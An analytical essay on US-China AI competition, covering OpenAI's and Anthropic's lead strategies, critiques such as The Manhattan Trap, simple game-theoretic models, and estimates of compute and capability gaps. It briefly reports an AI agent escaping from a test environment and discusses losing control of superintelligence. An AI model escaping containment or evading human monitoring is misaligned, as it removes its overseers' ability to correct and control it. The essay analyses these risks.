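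This is partly why OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. It said they would give "swing states", countries that could choose either American or Chinese AI, an incentive to choose American AI. But publishing weights undercuts the tier scheme, because anyone can download them, including developers in Tier III. OpenAI kept its best models closed and published weaker ones, but the published models have to be good to win customers from Chinese rivals, and better models also give more help to China.

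### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) put the plan into practice on 7 May with OpenAI for Countries, part of its Stargate project to build very large data centres. The programme offered governments help building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and a fund for local start-ups that the country and OpenAI would both pay into. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

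In a short security paper, OpenAI said the programme should extend America's technological lead and build a broad coalition for American-built AI. Partners would get a lot of computing power, but the world's most advanced AI infrastructure would stay in the United States. OpenAI also promised to control who had access to its models abroad and to assess the risks before each deployment, since some models might be too dangerous for some locations.

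The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a plan for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. *Introducing Stargate UK* said OpenAI would consider using up to 8,000 chips in Britain at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI also sought to work with the rest of Europe. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) notes that Europe and the United States built the world's financial infrastructure together, and proposes something similar for AI.

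The largest of these three projects, more than four times the size of the Norwegian one, was in the United Arab Emirates, a country ruled by hereditary monarchs. Amodei ranks undemocratic countries that host large data centres third among those who might misuse powerful AI. OpenAI's best defence is that the Emirates would build data centres anyway, and that American partners can impose security rules that Chinese suppliers would not. This may well be right about chips, but it is less convincing about democracy, because a government could follow every rule on chip security and still use AI to watch its own citizens.

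OpenAI has a large commercial interest in the programme. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) notes that the company needs to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off. Customers who bring in revenue may also strengthen the American lead, so OpenAI's commercial and strategic motives often favour the same deals. The two would conflict if the most profitable customer were a government that used AI for repression, and OpenAI's published principles do not specify who would decide such a case.

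### What OpenAI wanted in 2026

In July 2026 Altman still described AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, contrasted this with Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls. The sharper dispute that month was over open models. OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others in an open letter on open-source AI, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies meant it. According to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly backed the letter. Altman said people had suffered long-term harm whenever they gave up freedom for security.

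Anthropic did not want to ban open-weight models either. Besides its usual requests on chips and distillation, it wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter was a bigger change for OpenAI, because in 2025 Lehane had wanted data centres in Tier I countries to exclude Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides in the argument over whether to spread access or restrict it.

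In September OpenAI returned to the idea of a coalition, this time for safety. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared international standards and says the United States should lead the effort. National AI safety institutes would work through the American standards centre, and countries would classify and report AI incidents in the same way (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). American and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other of serious incidents. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) connects the proposal with Washington's approaches to Beijing. Unlike the coalition Altman wanted in 2024 to defeat authoritarian AI, this one would need at least some Chinese cooperation to work everywhere.

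OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* followed in October and promised proposals for pacing that would combine agreements among developers with government action. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue that AI should keep getting smarter but that developers should limit how far it surpasses humans. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

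The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes largely from training better predictors of data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

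perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he knew this would show competitors where the company stood.

A limit on perplexity alone would be weak, because a company could stop at the agreed level and keep making its model more capable by other means. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity. Outsiders also can't check the published scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

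The essay treats national rivalry as one of three ways to look at AI, alongside the commercial and the human. Altman and Brockman accept that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They say that every frontier laboratory, which taken literally includes Chinese ones, should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and they give governments no role. Nothing in the proposal would stop a Chinese or American developer that ignored it.

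A shared limit would also shrink the capability lead whenever it took effect, because the leader would have to stop there while its followers caught up. This would hurt OpenAI's plan less than Anthropic's, since a company keeps its customers and data centres during a pause in capability. Even so, Altman's willingness to leave superintelligence unbuilt is a third option of the kind he ruled out in 2024. OpenAI has acted on that willingness to some extent. It paused in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and says that the pause hurt its competitive position.

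### How widely other developers share the premise

Google has endorsed the premise but has not published a comparable plan. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote on the company's blog that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those values should work together, including on national security. The post set no target for the lead and did not say how to maintain it. Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms at the same time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had a different concern. Axios reports that in July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments, a danger that an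 American lead would not remove.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Despite their quarrels, OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported strict chip controls on China, and both want the government to promote American AI abroad. But Anthropic expects customers to choose the best model, while OpenAI counts winning customers as part of the lead.

Anthropic mainly asks Washington for bans, including on chip sales to China and on the release of models without adequate safeguards. Its plan depends on the government enforcing those bans for years, allied countries matching them, and chipmakers giving up the Chinese market. Anthropic has also begun to slow down on its own. Faisal reports that it is delaying the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

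OpenAI mainly asks Washington to remove obstacles by loosening export rules for most countries, allowing training on copyrighted works, and helping with energy and state regulation. OpenAI also needs foreign governments to choose American systems even when Chinese ones are cheaper, and investors to keep funding data centres before the revenue arrives. Its limits on superintelligence require competitors in both the United States and China to stop when they could continue.

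## The case that seeking a decisive lead defeats its own purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how to keep a lead over China, but both assume that having one makes democracies safer. Their critics think that an all-out effort to get far ahead would endanger the security and freedom that its supporters want to protect. The critics' arguments rest on different facts, so disproving one would not disprove the others.

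### Winning a race to something nobody can control

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the race to build it a suicide race because both sides would lose if either finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expected an American sprint to provoke a Chinese one, with both countries cutting corners on safety.

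Tegmark would let companies develop what he calls tool AI at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Companies would have to show that a product was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do, so AGI would stay off the market until somebody could show that it was safe. He wants the risk quantified, as it is for nuclear reactors, where he says the chance of a meltdown has to be below 0.0001% a year. By his account, nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AGI. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and could then press other countries to follow.

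The appeal to self-interest is the weak point because it depends on what each government believes about the risk. Tegmark notes that Amodei and other supporters of the entente strategy agree that AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of their own. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% may see the competition as an ordinary arms race rather than the suicide race Tegmark describes.

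A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rival. Let p be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and r the chance that China builds it if the United States holds back. Count losing control as a harm of 1, a superintelligence under Chinese control as a smaller harm h, and an American success as no harm at all. Building first has an expected harm of p, and holding back has an expected harm of r(p + (1 − p)h). The United States does better by building if

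r > p / (p + (1 − p)h).

If h is 0.5 and p is 10%, building makes sense once the chance of China going ahead passes 18%. That threshold rises to 67% if p is 50%, and to 95% if p is 90%. So a high risk of losing control weakens the case for racing, as Tegmark says. But someone who is certain that China will build superintelligence anyway can accept nearly all of his essay and still want America to build it first. The calculation also understates the case against racing, because it leaves out the risk of war, treats an American success as harmless and assumes that racing raises neither p nor r.

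Some supporters of racing argue that a lead would lower p. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the US government would have to want to use the lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. The developers, at least, have moved closer to Tegmark's position since 2024. OpenAI now wants limits on superintelligence, and Amodei wants a slower pace.

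### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely people are to lose control. They grant the beliefs that make a race look necessary, and argue that the same beliefs make it too dangerous to run. There are two:

1. The first state to develop superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its military capability has to jump suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or step in, and the jump has to be large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.
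2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the Americans finished. If they did finish, they might lose control of a system that could defeat any army, including their own. The sudden jump that creates the advantage also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. If the Americans kept control, a few people in a company or government agency would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier.

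In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects to score 10q by holding back and 2q + (1 − q) by racing, so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, about 11%. Even quite unreliable inspections could give each government that much confidence.

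A defender of seeking a decisive lead has reason to question the score of 2 for winning alone, which makes it only slightly better than an all-out race and much worse than mutual restraint. If winning alone is worth 9, restraint makes sense for each state only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hold back. At 9.9, the threshold rises to 91%, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who shares Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" will score winning alone high, while Katzke and Futerman score it low because they doubt that the winner's own democracy would survive.

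The paper also describes a case in which racing is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint, compared with 11% in the trust dilemma. Most of the difference comes from the value assigned to an American victory, which is treated as no loss in this case and as a nearly total loss in the trust dilemma. A defender of racing would most naturally deny that victory would be so bad, but that assumption is not one of the two that the paper lists.

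Defenders can also deny the sudden jump. In Anthropic's preferred future, the lead grows steadily over several years. Katzke and Futerman answer in a footnote that a country pulling ahead slowly would probably not get a decisive advantage, because its rivals would see the danger early and its methods would spread. Dropping the sudden jump also makes racing less urgent. If coming second isn't fatal, the United States has less reason to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe to avoid it.

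Even states in a trust dilemma can end up racing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, and argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could distinguish from those used for civilian AI. Such a distinction was more plausible in 2024. Companies with hundreds of millions of customers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a civilian AI company can also be a superintelligence project.

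### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. It concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that the real race to AGI is between American companies. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods will reach it.

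One of his co-authors gives more of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get industries to use AI, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a crash programme would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

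The spending figures are ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips. If so, China's restraint may partly result from American export controls, and supporters of the controls can count it as a success. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and public plans would not reveal a secret project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. This suggests that the government considers their knowledge sensitive, but not that it is racing.

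Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a good case against the claim that Beijing has a national programme to reach superintelligence first. But Amodei's argument depends only on Chinese companies being able to build powerful AI and on a government that would then use it. A company a few months behind could build it by following the Americans.

China's intentions still affect r, the chance that it would go ahead if America held back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did. Arbel and Tokson (2026) warn in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Similarly, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later decided that wrong estimates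 of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their haste to build the atomic bomb. Better intelligence about China's intentions would help. If Beijing gathered the country's best chips into one project and its leading laboratories stopped publishing, that would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

### From a better model to lasting dominance

Even if both countries are racing, the plans still need an explanation of how a better model would give a country power over other states. Bauschard asks for a specific gap in capability that changes what one side can do. His example is a cyberattack on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems cannot detect, stop or recover from. A model with a higher benchmark score gives a country no such advantage unless it works reliably in the real world, at scale, and faster than the other side can find countermeasures.

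Amodei's case is easiest to make for cyberattack, because software needs no minerals or factories and Claude Mythos Preview has already shown what a model can do. The same model also helped Firefox's developers fix their bugs, so a lead could strengthen defence as well as attack. The case is harder to make for nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that they would protect a country from powerful AI, but Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with AI. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI will change the nuclear balance at all or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. All these arguments concern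 a system that doesn't exist yet, and neither side has much evidence.

The advantage also has to last. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, because rivals soon learn what the leader has learned. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those technologies depend on manufacturing skill that outsiders find hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson think a country could make a military lead in AI permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. The military stick in Amodei's plan comes closest to such a threat.

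Recursive self-improvement is the best answer to the claim that leads don't last. Suppose that capability, in some agreed unit, keeps doubling and that the follower is always six months behind. If each doubling takes a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, but if it takes a month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth could stay that fast, because returns diminish and hardware becomes the bottleneck, and they expect rivals to catch up soon after they begin recursive self-improvement themselves. But the leader could remain 64 times as capable as a rival that had begun, for as long as the fast growth continued. Once growth slowed, a six-month lead would again matter little. A short lead could therefore be decisive for a while, and the coalition would have to reach its settlement in that time. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that the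 coalition would also be most likely to lose control of its AI during that period.

### Democracies, autocracies and everyone else

If a few people could use superintelligence to seize power, an American monopoly on it would endanger Americans too. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a monopoly could empower dictators at home. A system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if a democracy had built it. The contrast between democracies and autocracies doesn't account for either danger.

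Amodei doesn't leave them out, but most of the limits he proposes for democracies would need new laws.

Amodei's defenders can fairly argue that the type of government still matters, because courts, journalists and opposition parties can expose abuses that a one-party state would hide. Anders Corr adds in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* that the plan could bring democracy to China peacefully.

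Most countries belong to neither bloc. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenges the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes most governments' position as "managed dependency". One or two suppliers control several of the technologies that AI needs, so nearly every state depends on foreign suppliers and can only choose among them, spread the risk and negotiate terms.

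A state in that position bargains best when two suppliers want its business. If the entente strategy succeeded completely, the coalition offering to share AI's benefits would have no serious competitor, and other countries would have to rely on its goodwill. They have more influence before then, while the coalition still needs their support. A government that wanted protection could ask for chips and data centres on its own soil, which the coalition could not take back as easily as it could cancel a subscription. A democracy outside the coalition might therefore not want either side to win, even if it doesn't think China would be a kinder supplier.

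### Who gains from the story of a race

Rules against Chinese rivals help the companies that ask for them, such as Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its competitors, and a ban on distillation would protect its models from cheap imitation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

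Transformer describes how other technology companies have used the China argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. A year earlier, Altman had reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. SB 1047, a California bill, would have made AI companies test powerful models before release. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing it, with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

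Companies have used the same story to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which loses sales to export controls, calls them misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips, wants China to have fewer of them. Each company's position suits its business, so its support for a policy is very weak evidence that the policy is right.

But a policy can be both self-serving and right. To separate the two, it helps to look at what a company does when its argument costs it money. Anthropic gave up customers when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which counts in its favour, though the decision may also have earned it goodwill in Washington. It also helps to ask whether a company accepts the inconvenient implications of its argument. If a lead matters because it leaves time for safety, anyone who wants the lead should also accept binding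 safety rules. Anthropic asks for such rules, while campaigners against SB 1047 used China as a reason to avoid them.

Arguments about competition with China are better judged by the size of the effects involved than by the motives of the people making them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If the proposals reduced American developers' computing power by 2%, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, as Amodei guessed, the lead would shrink by about five days. Letting China buy enough chips to halve the American advantage would shrink it by six months. On these figures, competition with China is a serious argument for chip controls but a very poor one against safety testing.

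## How large the lead is and what it consists of

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were three to ten months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and how. The United States had seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to recent estimates. A compute lead that large should have produced a wider capability lead if additional chips improved models as directly as the case for export controls suggests.

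### The gap in months

Most estimates of the lead count the days between the release of a trailing model and the release of the first leading model that scored as high on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) does this for open-weight models, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led with 368.

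The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so any measurement of it depends a lot on the date. When they launched, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95.

An average avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. Both figures come from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model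 with capability C is expected to score

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by task length instead. METR, an independent evaluator, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. For open models it was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends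 held. This projection is uncertain because only a few models define each trend.

Other estimates are higher. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put American laboratories six to nine months ahead. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, in the evaluation that produced the jailbreaking figures Anthropic quotes. The best American model scored higher on nearly all of them, and its advantage was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, so the evaluation is better evidence of where the gap was widest than of how large it is now.

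None of these estimates reaches the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement may come from developers training on benchmark questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, either on purpose or because copies have spread across the web, which raises their models' scores faster than their abilities. The private benchmarks might also cover skills in which open models are weaker. With about 110 data points, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

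The gap varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity than the four months on Epoch AI's general index. The best open-weight model at cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Anthropic's most concrete example of a dangerous capability is finding and exploiting software flaws, so the cybersecurity figure may be more relevant to its argument than the general one.

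Analysts also disagree about how the gap has changed. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, finds that it was widest only a month earlier, when DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind, and that it has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. Old tests stop separating good models once the models all score highly, so the choice of tests matters more over long periods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that defined the state of the art in each.

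Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models closed. If one of those is closer to the American frontier than Kimi is, the open-weight lag overstates the American lead in capability.

Unreleased models also make the size of the lead harder to judge. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own record of its models' progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in response to OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores. His charts include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*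 (2026).

These models show that the American frontier is further along than the public can see. But they don't change how long ago American developers passed Kimi's level. For that, what counts is how long each company held its own model back:

gap in development = gap in release + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi for two weeks. The 64-day gap between the releases would then mean a gap of about 110 days in development. Outsiders rarely know how long either company held its model. American companies now have more reason to hold models back, for safety testing or because they use them internally, so release dates probably understate the lead somewhat. If a Chinese company had a strong unreleased model, that would have the opposite effect.

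### The gap in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about 9 to 1. Parrack considers this multiyear lead in compute more valuable than a lead of a few months in research. The ratio compares whole countries and includes chips that serve customers as well as those that developers use for research. Wang puts the ratio at about 7 to 1. Neither figure is official, and any such estimate depends on how the analyst treats smuggled chips and American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

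Another pair of figures makes the gap look much wider. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic said that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic took the figures from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps, most likely the one by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. They compare the companies' annual chip output rather than the total number of chips in each country. In September, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, and also put Huawei's output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

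The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production is larger than the gap between the national totals, partly because Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Chinese companies have Nvidia chips too, some bought legally and some smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The production comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap.

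Epoch AI expects the production gap to widen because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. By 2028, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

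Anthropic's forecast of an 11-fold American advantage under tighter controls compares national totals, and Anthropic credits it only to "one study". The figure looks like a small improvement on today's 9 to 1, but the ratio could fall if Washington loosened the controls. CFR calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

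Individual data centres are easier to check than national totals, because satellites can photograph them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much computing equipment the site could support, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment. Water vapour above one cooling tower and blurred fans on others suggested that three of the buildings were running, while the fourth showed no sign of it yet.

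Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the site probably contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They converted these into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C equals about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

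Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. China could still have many smaller ones, so the comparison is better evidence about the largest clusters than about the national total. But Huawei's sales also suggest that China is behind in total computing power. All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million.

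H100-equivalents measure calculations per second, and by that measure a B200 is more than three times as powerful as a 910C. But how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory often limits its speed when it runs a finished model on long documents. The B200 can move data slightly less than twice as fast as the 910C, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are therefore at less of a disadvantage in serving some customers than in training models.

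### Why nine times the compute buys only months

If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a ninefold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of 19 months, at least twice as long as most of the measured gaps.

Part of the explanation is that companies, rather than countries, train models. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and in the United States several rival companies divide the share that does. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. The delay shrinks further if the Chinese developer keeps adding chips while it catches up.

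| American advantage in compute | Delay if Chinese compute stays the same | Delay if Chinese compute quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times (whole countries) | 19 months | 10 months |
| 3.5 times (leading laboratories) | 11 months | 5 months |

The last figure is close to what Epoch AI and Mozilla measured. The match is partly luck, since both fourfold rates are guesses, but the table shows that a ninefold national lead and a gap of a few months can easily both be true. At Amodei's rate, four months of progress is equivalent to having only about 1.6 times as much computing power (4^(4/12)).

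Kaplan's essay exposes a weakness in this arithmetic, which assumes that American developers use their extra chips for larger training runs. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models were far below that number, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

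A Chinese company could manage that. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and developers typically get around 40% of the peak in training. At that rate the chips at Horinger would need

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or about five weeks. Even at the low end of Cottier and Bye's range, they would need less than twelve. So the size of a single training run can't be what keeps Chinese developers behind models like these.

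Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress, which Amodei called shifting the curve, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Seven months earlier, in May, Anthropic had written that most gains in AI performance had historically come "from simply using more" compute. Both statements can be true if the balance has changed, because Anthropic was describing more than a decade and Kaplan only the last few years. But the May paper did not indicate that Anthropic's own recent models owed so little to bigger training runs. Kaplan's account deserves some weight because it is awkward for Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls, although it also makes the company look efficient.

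His finding does not undercut the May paper's other argument, that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods first. The 10²⁶ operations cover the training of one model, not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it with so little compute. Anthropic wrote that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage," and Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

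An algorithmic lead is harder to keep than a lead in chips because, as Arbel and Tokson argue, rivals soon learn what the leader has learned. This is a problem for the entente strategy. If methods take a few months to spread, the leader stays a few months ahead however many more experiments it runs. Its chips let it find the next method sooner, but its rivals then get that method sooner too, a few months after the leader.

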